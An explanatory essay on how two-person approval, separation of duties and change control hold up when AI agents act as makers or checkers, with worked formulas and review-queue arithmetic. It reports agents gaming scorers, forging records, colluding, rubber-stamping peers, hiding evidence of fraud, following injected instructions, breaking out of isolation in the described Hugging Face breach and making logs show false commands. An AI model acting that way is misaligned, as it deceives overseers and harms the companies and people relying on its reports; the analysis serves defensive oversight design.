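# Where two-person approval and change-management rules fail for AI agents, and where they still work

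## What does a second person's approval protect, and what does it assume?

Dual control is any rule that prevents one party from completing a sensitive action alone. Banks apply it to payments, armed forces to nuclear weapons, and software companies to changes in the systems their customers use. Usually one person, the maker, proposes or prepares the action, and a second person, the checker, must approve it before it takes effect. Many organisations also use change management, a set of procedures for reviewing, scheduling, releasing and reversing changes to running systems. In *Organizational Change Management in SRE*, Google's site reliability engineers call this change control, because "change management" can also refer to how an organisation and its staff adapt to change.

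These rules were developed for people. An AI agent, a language model that pursues a task by taking actions through tools (running a command, editing a record, sending a payment), can now take the maker's place and sometimes the checker's. Whether the rules still work depends on what they protected and on conditions that the people who wrote them could take for granted.

### Three precedents

Launching a missile from an American silo requires two keys, placed too far apart for one person to turn both within a short interval, according to *Two-man rule*, an entry on the nuclear command website President and the Bomb. The rule also applies well beyond launches. The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), which binds every unit that operates, maintains, guards or moves the weapons, requires that a lone individual never be able to perform "an incorrect act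 or unauthorized procedure" on a weapon or a critical component. Units mark out no-lone zones, where at least two authorised people must be present during any task.

The two-person rule requires more than the presence of two people. Each must be certified as personally reliable, know the task's safety requirements, be able to detect a wrong act promptly, and step in at once to stop it. A violation occurs as soon as a lone person has the opportunity to tamper, even if that person touches nothing. Under Air Force rules, one member of a team of more than two may use a lavatory inside the zone unobserved, provided that the room gives no access to the weapon.

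Banks call their version maker-checker, and its best-known failure happened at Citibank in August 2020, when the bank had to send $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) recounts that the payment program, Flexcube, could handle this transaction only as a full repayment of the loan, so staff had to divert the principal to an internal account by filling in three fields. According to the trial court's findings, the maker and the checker, who both worked for a contractor, and a senior Citibank manager who gave the final approval all believed that one field was enough. Citibank paid out nearly $900 million, three years before the loans came due.

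Some lenders sent the money back and others kept about $500 million. A federal district court let them keep it in 2021, an appeals court overturned that ruling in 2022, and Citibank settled with all ten remaining lenders that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020), a running record of the case.

Software companies use a second person's approval for changes to code and settings. Amazon Web Services (2021), Amazon's cloud-computing business, described its practice in comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), attaching an article by its engineer Clare Liguori. If an engineer wants to raise the number of requests that a service accepts, the new value goes into a version-controlled repository, where another member of the team that runs the service must approve it. An automated pipeline blocks any change that nobody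 has reviewed. It tests reviewed changes in copies of the real system and releases them to customers, usually with nobody watching. Because no person approves the change after the review, the reviewer must judge whether the change is correct, whether the tests are sufficient, whether monitoring would reveal a fault, and whether the team could safely undo the change. One sample checklist also includes checking that every other change this one depends on is already live.

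Four more terms from this field recur later. A staged rollout releases a change to a small part of a system first and widens it only if nothing goes wrong. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* requires one for every non-emergency release. A change window is a scheduled period when an organisation allows changes, and a change freeze is a period when it forbids them, though senior staff can usually approve exceptions. At Amazon, for example, a release on a "restricted" day needs a director's approval and one on a "blocked" day needs a vice-president's, according to the software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer. A rollback returns a system to its state before a change.

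### From two keys to written controls

Requiring a second person's approval is a much older idea than computers. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) names a control system for AI agents after the Three Departments of imperial China, where a secretariat drafted, a chancellery reviewed and a department of state affairs executed. Bank safe-deposit boxes need two keys to open. Roger Needham, a British computer scientist, pointed out in 1973 that the same arrangement would suit computers, and security researchers soon listed it among their design principles as "separation of privilege". They reasoned that if a lock needs two keys, different people, organisations or programs can hold them, so one accident, one successful lie or one disloyal insider is not enough to open it.

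Accountants had long used a related control called separation of duties, which splits a process so that no one party can carry out all the steps needed to commit and hide a wrong. One person enters an invoice, another pays it, and a third reconciles the account at the end of the month. Unlike in dual control, the parties do different jobs, often on different days, and never need to look at the same act together.

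David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought the accountants' practice into computer security in 1987. Military security policy concentrated on keeping secrets, but Clark and Wilson argued that businesses worry more about keeping records correct. They said a computer system should let people alter records only through fixed procedures and should divide the steps of a transaction among several people. That October, specialists met at Bentley College to respond to Clark and Wilson's paper, and NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records the specialists' work towards a model of information integrity.

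NIST now includes both ideas in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls. Control AC-5, separation of duties, aims to reduce "the risk of malevolent activity without collusion", according to its discussion text in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*. For example, the staff who grant access to a system should not also run its audits. Under control AC-3(2), dual authorization, an organisation chooses which commands or actions need approval from two authorised people before they execute. In the public copy of that entry, myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, NIST also advises organisations to consider rotating the duty to reduce the chance of collusion, and to weigh the risk of waiting for a second approval when public safety calls for an immediate response. The Air Force makes a similar exception for emergencies that threaten people or a weapon,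 but does not count war-plan exercises as emergencies.

A second person's approval protects against dishonesty and mistakes. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a guidance sheet for state agencies, says that a dishonest employee would have to collude with at least one other, and that a second operator will often catch mistakes that the first one made or missed. Deterring dishonesty requires only that the second person be honest and able to refuse, while catching mistakes also requires attention and knowledge. AI agents add a third threat, misalignment, in which a system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend, and dual control may neither deter nor catch it.

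### How one agent action takes effect

Suppose a company asks an agent to free up space on a server. The language model at the agent's core only produces text, which at some point includes a request, in a fixed format, to use the delete tool on a certain folder. This request is the proposal, and nothing has happened to the folder yet.

The software around the model checks the request against a set of rules. It might let the agent list files without asking anyone, refuse to let it touch the backups, and for this deletion show a person an approval prompt, which is a request to allow or refuse one action. If the person allows it, a program with the necessary permissions carries out the deletion. The software logs the action and returns the result to the model, which proposes its next step. One task can involve many such loops. Jing contrasts this with a chatbot, because a person can correct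 a chatbot's wrong answer before anyone acts on it, but an agent that produces a wrong action has already acted.

In this sequence, the agent is the maker and the person at the prompt is the checker. Jing's design has four roles. A planner drafts actions, a policy gate checks each one, an executor runs only those that pass, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. The gate is a fixed program that applies written rules, though in interactive use a person may decide whether to give the agent wider access.

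Jing's design focuses mostly on the time between approval and execution. When the gate approves a file, it records a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the file's exact bytes. The executor recomputes the digest just before running the file and refuses if the two differ. Each approval works only once. Jing's first version fingerprinted only the description of the intended action, so an agent could get approval for one file, replace its contents, and have the new contents run.

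### Five assumptions

Dual control works as well as it does because its assumptions about the people involved usually hold. The written rules include only some of these assumptions.

Two-person approval assumes that the checker has time to examine each case. An Air Force pair stays together for the whole task, so the checking takes as many hours as the work. At Amazon Web Services, one engineer writes a change and a colleague reads it, both at human speed, and unreviewed changes wait. An agent taking thousands of actions a day may well produce work faster than a checker can examine it.

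Two-person approval also assumes that the checker understands the case about as well as the maker does. The Air Force therefore requires people who can recognise a wrong act in the particular task, and it allows a visitor without the qualifications into a no-lone zone only under the escort of a qualified pair. Amazon Web Services gets much the same result by requiring a reviewer from the team that runs the service. Approval from someone unfamiliar with the work would satisfy a rule that counted only signatures, and it would still deter some theft, but it would catch few mistakes.

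Two-person approval also assumes independence, meaning that the checker does not fail in the cases where the maker fails. Independence can break down because the two people collude, which NIST's advice to rotate the duty addresses. It can also break down innocently, when both hold the same false belief. Rotation is little help there if everyone on the roster learned from the same manual. Three people at Citibank looked at the Revlon payment, and none of them conspired. They all misunderstood Flexcube in the same way, so the second and third people did not catch the error.

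The person who approves an action is personally accountable for the approval. A member of the US armed forces who breaks the central provisions of the two-person rule violates Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice and may also face administrative discipline. Civilian penalties are milder, but an approver can usually be identified and has a job and a reputation to lose. This gives them a reason to read before signing and some backing when they refuse. The matching concept in computer security is the "principal", the entity that receives authority from a system and is accountable for using it.

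Finally, approval assumes that the checker sees exactly what will take effect. Two officers who turn two keys perform the launch itself, so there is no gap between what they approve and what happens. A payment checker relies on a screen. Before the Revlon money left, Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would go out of the bank, but not the amount. The staff expected the interest to go out, and they continued. Software teams narrow the gap by having the pipeline release only the version that a colleague reviewed, and Jing's fingerprint does the same for a single action.

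### The arithmetic

The value of a second check, and the cost of losing independence, fit into a short formula. Let the maker get an action wrong with probability p, and let the checker catch a share d of the errors. The share of all actions that are wrong and pass anyway is then

p(1 − d).

If the maker gets p = 1% of actions wrong and the checker catches d = 90% of those errors, 0.1% of actions go through with an error. In 10,000 payments, the maker makes 100 errors and the checker misses 10.

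This supposes that the checker is equally likely to catch any error. Now let s be the probability that, when the maker errs, the checker has the same blind spot and so cannot notice. Errors inside the blind spot all pass, and errors outside it pass at the old rate, which gives

p[s + (1 − s)(1 − d)].

With s = 0.3, 30 of the 100 errors fall in the blind spot and pass. The checker examines the other 70 and misses 7. In total, 37 errors in 10,000 get through, or 0.37%. That is nearly four times the earlier figure, although the checker is just as careful.

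An organisation unhappy with this result might want to add a third person. The table keeps p at 1% and d at 90%, and assumes that the second checker has the same blind spot as the first but otherwise errs independently.

| Chance of a shared blind spot (s) | Wrong actions that pass one checker | Wrong actions that pass two checkers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.19% | 0.11% |
| 0.3 | 0.37% | 0.31% |
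| 1 | 1.00% | 1.00% |

If the checkers share no blind spot, a second checker removes nine-tenths of the errors the first one missed. If they all miss the same 30% of errors (s = 0.3), the second checker removes only about a sixth of what the first one missed, and replacing the first checker with one who catches 99% of the other errors would do no better. Adding checkers or making them more careful cannot reduce the share of all actions that are wrong and still pass below p times s, here 0.3%. Citibank's payment belongs in the bottom row.

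The values of p, d and s are illustrative, and the formula's simplifications make the control look more effective than it is. The formula holds d constant, but a checker with too many cases will catch fewer errors in each. It counts all errors equally, whether they are misplaced commas or $900 million mistakes. It also assumes that errors are accidental and unrelated to what the checker can see. A maker who wanted a wrong action to pass would look for the checker's blind spot and put the action there, so s would be close to 1.

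## Does dual control guard equally against error, fraud and misalignment?

An agent in a company's accounts department proposes to pay $50,000 to a supplier the company has never paid, and a clerk has to approve the payment. Her screen shows the supplier's name, a bank account number, the amount, and the agent's one-line explanation of what the payment is for.

An agent's request may be wrong because the agent misread an invoice, because someone inside or outside the company is using it to steal, or because it is pursuing an aim that nobody gave it. The approver's screen could look the same in all three cases, but the approval protects the company differently in each.

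### Error

Approval guards against error by giving a second person a chance to catch it. If the agent read $5,000 as $50,000, the clerk can open the invoice and see the mistake. An agent that makes a mistake by accident has not tried to hide it, so the evidence is still in the file. The formula p(1 − d) applies to this case.

Approvers find it harder to notice when an agent has misunderstood its task. Luitel (2026) imagines a shopper who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. When the shopper disputes the charge, the retailer can show an order from the shopper's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. Each record may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task. Anyone approving the order at the payment service would have seen nothing wrong with it.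 The approver therefore needs to see the request the agent was working from as well as the resulting payment.

Sometimes a mistake arises only from the combination of several actions. *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) describes an unnamed technology company where one agent handled sales, another booked the revenue, a third bought in outside services and a fourth adjusted commissions. No agent held conflicting permissions, and every access review passed. After nine months, an internal audit found 87 deals on which the company had paid more in commission than it earned. An approver at any one step would have seen a proper transaction. Acciarri and Sullivan work for PwC, which advises on such controls, so the case deserves some caution.

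### Fraud

Dual control deters fraud by forcing a dishonest employee to find an accomplice. Asking is risky because the colleague may refuse, and may also report the request. If the colleague agrees, the second check doesn't stop the theft.

Suppose the thief gains G if the colleague agrees, the colleague reports the approach with probability q, and a report costs the thief L in lost work, prosecution and disgrace. Leaving aside colleagues who quietly refuse, asking pays only if

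(1 − q)G > qL,

which means that q must be below G/(G + L). If the two would split the $50,000, G is $25,000. If L is $500,000, the thief should not ask without being more than 95% sure of the colleague's silence. The figures are invented, but they show how even a small chance that the colleague will talk can be enough.

Competition authorities raise q deliberately. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives the example of a European cartel of truck makers. The European Commission fined the group €2.93 billion, but MAN, which had revealed the cartel, received full immunity from a fine of around €1.2 billion.

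If the maker and the checker are both software, most of this deterrent disappears. An agent has no job or reputation to lose, whoever is legally liable for its conduct. Developers can lower its reward in training, take away its tools or bar it from transactions. But Idowu and colleagues point out that investigators can rarely work out which part of a model or its training produced the conduct. A developer can also alter a barred model slightly and put it back to work at almost no cost.

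Warning agents about monitoring also seems to do little to reduce collusion. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers told agents that their behaviour, their reasoning or both would be monitored. The warnings generally reduced collusion only marginally. Agents that the researchers had nudged towards collusion colluded significantly more when warned that their thoughts would be monitored.

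A company also can't count on the software checker to report wrongdoing. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes a simulation in which most of the leading models tested, acting as agents, suppressed evidence of fraud and harm for the sake of company profit.

Two agents can also stop checking each other without planning to. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies a ten-round game in which two copies of a model each complete a task and then accept or reject the other's work. They may accept only after reading the other's complete work log. The logs run to thousands of characters and the agents can exchange only about 1,000, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject. But the other's work is correct in 87% of rounds, and the agents learn after each round whether their verdicts were right, so this agent repeatedly learns that it was wrong. After a few rounds it begins to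 accept work it has not checked, and its partner does the same. In the earlier study that Luo and colleagues build on, this happened in 93.6% of runs across ten models.

The scoring explains the drift. If the work is correct with probability p and a correct verdict earns 10 points, blind acceptance earns 10p on average and rejection earns 10(1 − p). At p = 0.87, that is 8.7 points against 1.3. A penalty for accepting bad work helps only if it is large. At p = 0.87, the penalty must be more than twelve times the reward for accepting good work before rejection scores better. At p = 0.99, it must be about 197 times the reward. The more reliable the maker, the stronger the checker's incentive to accept work without reading it. A human clerk whose manager complains about every needless delay has a similar incentive.

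The game is artificial, since an office would soon drop a rule that blocks everything. Luo and colleagues also trained one model out of the habit by rewarding it for having the evidence rather than for guessing right. The share of rounds in which both agents accepted unchecked work fell from 65.0% to 1.0%.

People who use agents to commit fraud can still go to prison, so some deterrent remains. But a thief who gives the job to an agent no longer has to risk asking a colleague to help. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) found in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* that language models were far more likely than people to carry out fully unethical instructions. Explicit prohibitions written for the task reduced this but usually did not end it.

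*Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, the Max Planck Society's summary of the same research, lists the models as GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. All are old, and current models may refuse more often. Human participants also cheated more when they could delegate to a machine, and over 80% cheated when they only had to set it a goal.

In the formula, giving the job to a compliant agent brings q close to zero. But the agent's logs may record the thief's instruction, whereas a private conversation with a colleague would leave no written record. The logs deter theft only if someone other than the thief keeps and reads them.

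### One agent with several people's duties

The NHI Management Group, a trade site on the security of software accounts, describes how a single agent can undo the separation of duties in supplier payments. The agent creates the supplier's record with one tool request, submits the payment request with another, and confirms completion with a third. Each permission looks harmless, but an employee who directs an agent with all three can perform duties that the company meant to keep apart.

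Many companies run reports that list staff with conflicting duties. Nanda, who has advised on such systems, writes in *When Your AI Procurement Agent Goes Rogue* that an agent does not appear in these reports because the software does not treat it as a user with a role. He adds that companies often tolerate the same gap among people. For example, auditors flag a buyer who both creates an order and confirms that the goods arrived, and nothing changes.

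Using several agents does not solve the problem if one person instructs them all or if the agents can approve one another's work. According to an industry analysis that Jing cites, agents can approve their own requests by passing them to each other, although a person cannot approve her own. To keep the duties separate, a company would have to trace each step back to the person who gave the instruction and require different people at different steps.

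*Segregation of duties*, from New Zealand's Serious Fraud Office, lists fake vendors, fraudulent payments and concealment among the risks when one person holds duties that a company should split. In the $50,000 case, an employee might have the agent register a fictitious supplier, produce its invoice and record a delivery. The order, invoice and delivery record would then match because one person was behind all of them, so reading them more carefully would not help the clerk detect the fraud.

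### An outsider with an insider's access

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material an agent will read, such as a web page, an email or an invoice. The attack works because a language model receives both its user's instructions and the material as text, and cannot reliably tell which text has authority. The agent then acts for the attacker, with the access the company gave it. The company's logs show the right agent using its own login to do something it is allowed to do.

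The Serious Fraud Office also warns of spoofing, in which a stranger's message appears to come from a trusted source and an employee acts on it. Prompt injection is a similar attack on software. If text hidden in an invoice causes the agent to register a new supplier with the attacker's bank account, the clerk is a real obstacle because the text doesn't control her. But the text can influence the explanation she reads, because the agent writes it. A software checker that reads the same invoice may follow the same hidden instructions.

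Telling an agent to seek approval is a weak defence. Jing gave three models a written instruction to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had each judge 150 cases five times. Together they permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. One model treated the request "please execute this" as approval.

Jing's policy gate treats an agent that misbehaves by itself and one that an attacker has taken over as the same adversary, and applies fixed rules to the action whatever the agent's explanation. In tests, the full system cut the success rate of attacks from 98.3% to 7.7%, but it also refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks. Much of the final improvement came from a sandbox, which limits what a program can access even after approval.

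Rules like these suit files and commands, but a correctly formatted payment to a registered supplier breaks none of them unless the company has written a rule about new suppliers.

### Misalignment

Misalignment need not involve a thief, and the agent's unintended aim can be mundane. In reward hacking, for example, a model trained with rewards earns them in a way its developers did not want. Suppose developers scored the accounts agent on how many invoices it cleared, and a $50,000 invoice has no delivery record. The agent should report that it cannot clear the invoice, but it might instead write the delivery record itself.

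The clerk cannot rely on the agent's description of such a payment. If the agent made an honest mistake, its description may be wrong too, but it will often conflict with something else in the file. A misaligned agent both chooses the payment and describes it, so it favours whatever wording will get the payment approved. Training can make this worse if it rewards the agent for getting approval, because it then rewards persuasive descriptions whether or not they are true.

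A second instance of the same model may not count as a second party. Two employees have different interests, histories and consciences, but two instances of a model share the same weights (the numbers that training produced), so an unintended aim in the instance proposing an action is probably also in the one reviewing it. The reviewer could then approve a wrong action without the two ever communicating. A model from another developer helps to the extent that it fails in different cases, which researchers can measure.

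In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave models in simulated companies access to email and company information to see whether they would behave like disloyal insiders, and some did. The researchers had contrived these situations, but in July 2026 something comparable happened to a real company.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and ran them under weaker safeguards than its public products have. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some tasks were impossible. Agents stuck on these found a way to leave each other messages, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

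METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. No person directed it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could pass tasks they could not solve.

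OpenAI had not applied its automated review of agents' actions to these tests, so the breach is not evidence of how well a human approver would have done. It is some evidence about whether agents will act as a check on one another.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, none of which did. Some reasoned that it was not their task, and some saw no way to reach anyone and did not look for one. Others took their concerns to the message board instead.

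The agents also accepted approvals from each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead. That message would have satisfied a rule that required only "a second party's approval".

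Some agents refused to take part. One agent asked the board to approve or veto its plan to email a researcher and request access to data. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person), and the first agent complied. Dual control worked between these two agents, but the one that cast the veto had earlier found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers.

The breach also supports the suspicion that agents' descriptions of their changes can mislead. METR found agents that gave malicious changes bland, false labels, including one described as temporary diagnostics. Some agents also learned to make their activity logs show one command while a different one ran. This happened in about 7% of the transcripts, always in small tests, and the preparations remained visible. The agents said they were trying to fool the scorer, not people. Even so, a checker who works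 from a log has to know that the maker cannot change it.

METR's findings have limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could redact non-public information. They had far more material than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. Those agents mostly ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models tested.

OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software of its public product. It also says its monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, had it been running. These are the company's own retrospective tests, but they are a reason not to expect agents in an accounts department to attack at the rate seen here, 700 out of 1,200.

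### The $50,000 payment under each threat

The table treats the two kinds of fraud separately, because the clerk has to look in different places.

| Threat | What has happened | What the clerk must look at | Safeguard that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The agent misread a $5,000 invoice | The invoice itself and the original request | The second look, if she reads only the agent's summary |
| Fraud by an employee | The employee had the agent invent the supplier, the invoice and the delivery | Who instructed each step, and whether anyone else received the goods | Separation of duties, because one person controls every document |
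| Fraud by an outsider | Hidden text in a document made the agent register the attacker's account | The supplier's details, from a source the agent did not read or supply | Access control, because the agent's login is genuine |
| Misalignment | The agent forged a delivery record to clear an invoice | Delivery records that the agent cannot write or change | The agent's explanation, and a checker that runs on the same model |

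The clerk does not know whether she is facing error, fraud or misalignment. If the agent made a mistake, the paperwork will often show it. If someone is stealing through the agent, or the agent has forged a record, the paperwork may well match the payment, so she has to check elsewhere, for example by asking the warehouse whether anything arrived. Even that is not enough if her screen shows a different payment from the one that will go out, as thieves have arranged with holders of cryptocurrency wallets.

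## What happens when an agent acts faster than people can review?

The clerk with the $50,000 request had one payment to judge and time to call the warehouse. Suppose her company runs 50 agents, each taking 20 actions an hour for eight hours a day, for a total of 8,000 actions a day. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each, a day's review takes 267 hours, the work of about 44 people reviewing for six hours each.

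These numbers are only an illustration, and they underestimate the reviewers' workload. Twenty actions an hour is one every three minutes, which is slow for software. Two minutes is enough time to read a payment request but not to check it with anyone.

### How long a request waits

Forty-four reviewers could handle 7,920 actions a day, so the backlog would grow by 80 every day. A forty-fifth would bring capacity just above the load, but requests would still wait a long time, because they arrive unevenly and reviewers who fall behind would have almost no spare time to catch up.

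The simplest queue formula gives the size of the delay. If each reviewer has a separate queue and requests arrive at random, the average time from request to decision is

service time / (1 − utilisation).

Service time is the two minutes a review takes, and utilisation is the share of the reviewer's time spent on requests. At 90% utilisation, a decision takes 20 minutes on average. At 99%, it takes 200 minutes. In the company above, 45 reviewers would be 98.8% busy and a decision would take about 162 minutes. With 50 reviewers, it would take about 18 minutes.

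The formula applies to a queue that has run long enough to settle, so one that starts empty every morning would not reach 200 minutes by evening. If all 45 reviewers drew from one shared queue, the average would fall further, to about five minutes. But they might then receive requests from any part of the company, including ones they do not understand.

Even an 18-minute wait before each step cuts an agent from 20 steps an hour to about three. The queue then shortens, but only because the slower agents ask for approval less often, and the company has lost most of the speed it wanted from them.

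When requests arrive faster than people can review them, the delay keeps growing instead of settling around an average. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) simulates central approval of drafts in a data-sharing system that AI agents use. At the lowest drafting rate, three approvers kept up with 200 participants but fell steadily behind with 500. With 5,000 participants, the system would need 37 to 50 approvers at that rate and 109 to 150 at the middle rate.

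### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the shared version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

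The company reached its target in the tenth month. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, because the workforce grew too, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Measure | Before the surge | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
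| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewer checked | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Reviewers did not speed up as the load grew, and the company sent more and more changes to AI review and automatic approval instead. The 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge or close rose through 2025 to about 66 hours, then fell. For pull requests that still got a written human review, it peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

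Quality did not visibly suffer. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that nobody merged rose from 9% to 15%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository.

These results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but they are too weak to show that the missing reviews had caught little. An unnoticed fault leads to no revert, the surge in new pull requests dilutes the share of reverts, and the company's data contained no record of outages or other incidents. The results could easily miss one rare but serious mistake.

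The doubling may overstate AI's effect because the developers chose when to start using it. For this reason, He and colleagues prefer a more cautious estimate, that AI use multiplied each developer's output by about 1.46. The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so other companies will probably gain less.

Human review has also declined for high-volume accounts in open-source projects. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined pull requests from 224 organisations with AI projects, up to June 2026. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, the same share as in early 2024. For accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, the share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to 40% in a fixed set of active projects.

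Reviewers' comments per thousand lines also fell, to 36% of their early-2024 rate on AI-written changes and 46% on other changes. Some reviewers may have read carefully and found nothing to say, but there was so much more code that this cannot be the whole explanation unless its quality had also improved a great deal.

### Five ways to ask people less often

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes the common arrangement, in which software refuses any action on a block list, runs any action on an allow list, and sends the rest to a person. Companies can also score actions by risk, review only a sample, or approve whole plans at once. Each of these saves reviewers' time by leaving something unreviewed.

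A block list leaves out whatever its writers did not foresee. It may forbid the command that deletes a folder, but an agent can often get the same result another way. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) includes a test case with a deletion command encoded as what looks like a meaningless string of letters. Numerical limits, which financial markets use to stop oversized orders, are harder to evade by rewording a command because they apply to the amount.

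An allow list doesn't account for combinations of actions. Reading a file, writing to another file and publishing a project may each be routine, but an agent allowed to do all three can copy a password into a public file and publish it without asking anyone for approval.

Under escalation by risk, a person reviews only the actions that look dangerous. Huang and Zhou sort actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB, adds the money at stake and uncertainty. A person would review a large transfer to a new counterparty but not the assembly of documents. Nobody reviews the actions that score low, so the method misses any dangerous action it scores as low-risk.

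Even the actions that score high can be too many for people to review. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), AI monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. Reading every flagged transcript would take about 110 full-time reviewers at two minutes each, and most transcripts probably need longer. OpenAI's reporting implies that it escalated between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its internal coding sessions. The agent has also usually acted by the time someone reads the transcript, so this kind of review is not approval.

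Sampling usually catches common faults but often misses rare ones. If reviewers check a random 5% of the 8,000 actions, they read 400, which takes about 13 hours. If 80 of the 8,000 are harmful, the sample has a 98% chance of including at least one. If only eight are harmful, the chance is 34%. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, who could not use AI to answer. If those people did not understand the work, the company would have to stop it, along with any release that depended on it. Because staff would not know which work the auditors would choose, they would have a reason to understand all of it.

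Approving whole plans reduces the review work most. If each plan covers 40 actions, the 8,000 actions become 200 plans, which six people could review at ten minutes each. But the approver sees only an intention, such as "delete old logs to free up space", and the agent later decides which logs count as old. Jing's fingerprint, which ties an approval to the exact contents of a file, cannot help because the agent has not yet written the later steps. A pull request avoids this problem because the reviewer sees the finished work before it takes effect, but payments and deletions usually have no such draft to review.

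### Safety depends on the filter

Suppose that eight of the 8,000 actions are harmful. The filter, meaning whatever combination of lists and scores the company uses, escalates 90% of the harmful ones, and people catch half of those. The number that get through is

8 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) = 4.4.

On average, reviewers never see 0.8 of these, and they see but approve the other 3.6. The checker's detection rate, d in the earlier formula, is now the filter's rate multiplied by the reviewer's.

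| Harmful actions that the filter escalates | Escalated harmful actions that people catch | Harmful actions that get through, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 4.4 |
| 100% | 50% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 100% | 0.8 |
| 99% | 40% | 4.8 |

Perfect reviewers would still let 0.8 through, because they never see those actions. The last row shows what can happen if a company makes its filter more cautious, so that it escalates 99% of harmful actions. The filter will also escalate more harmless ones, and if the extra reading lowers the reviewers' catch rate from 50% to 40%, more harm gets through than before.

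Stricter screening can add a lot of human review. In the simulated data-sharing system of *Subjects, Not Authors*, a stricter rule raised the share of drafts that needed human review from 36.8% to 71.1%. In the company with 50 agents, a filter that escalates 90% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones would send people about 407 cases a day. Reviewing them would take under 14 hours in total, but only about one in 57 would be harmful.

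The 90% figure also applies only to accidents. It could be close to zero against a thief or a misaligned agent that seeks out the filter's blind spots.

### Reviewer attention as a budget

Turan treats a reviewer's attention as a limited supply that every escalation uses up. Of 125 actions by coding agents, mostly chosen to be hard, Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. A language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and a filter escalated those above a threshold. Turan counted a forbidden action that ran as 50 times worse than a needless escalation. Under that weighting, the best policy was to escalate almost everything.

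A language model playing three characters, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, also labelled the 125 actions. The pragmatic character called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Agreement among the three was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where zero means no more agreement than chance would produce and one means complete agreement. The result suggests that the meaning of "risky" depends a good deal on the rater's tolerance for risk, but it does not measure how much human reviewers disagree.

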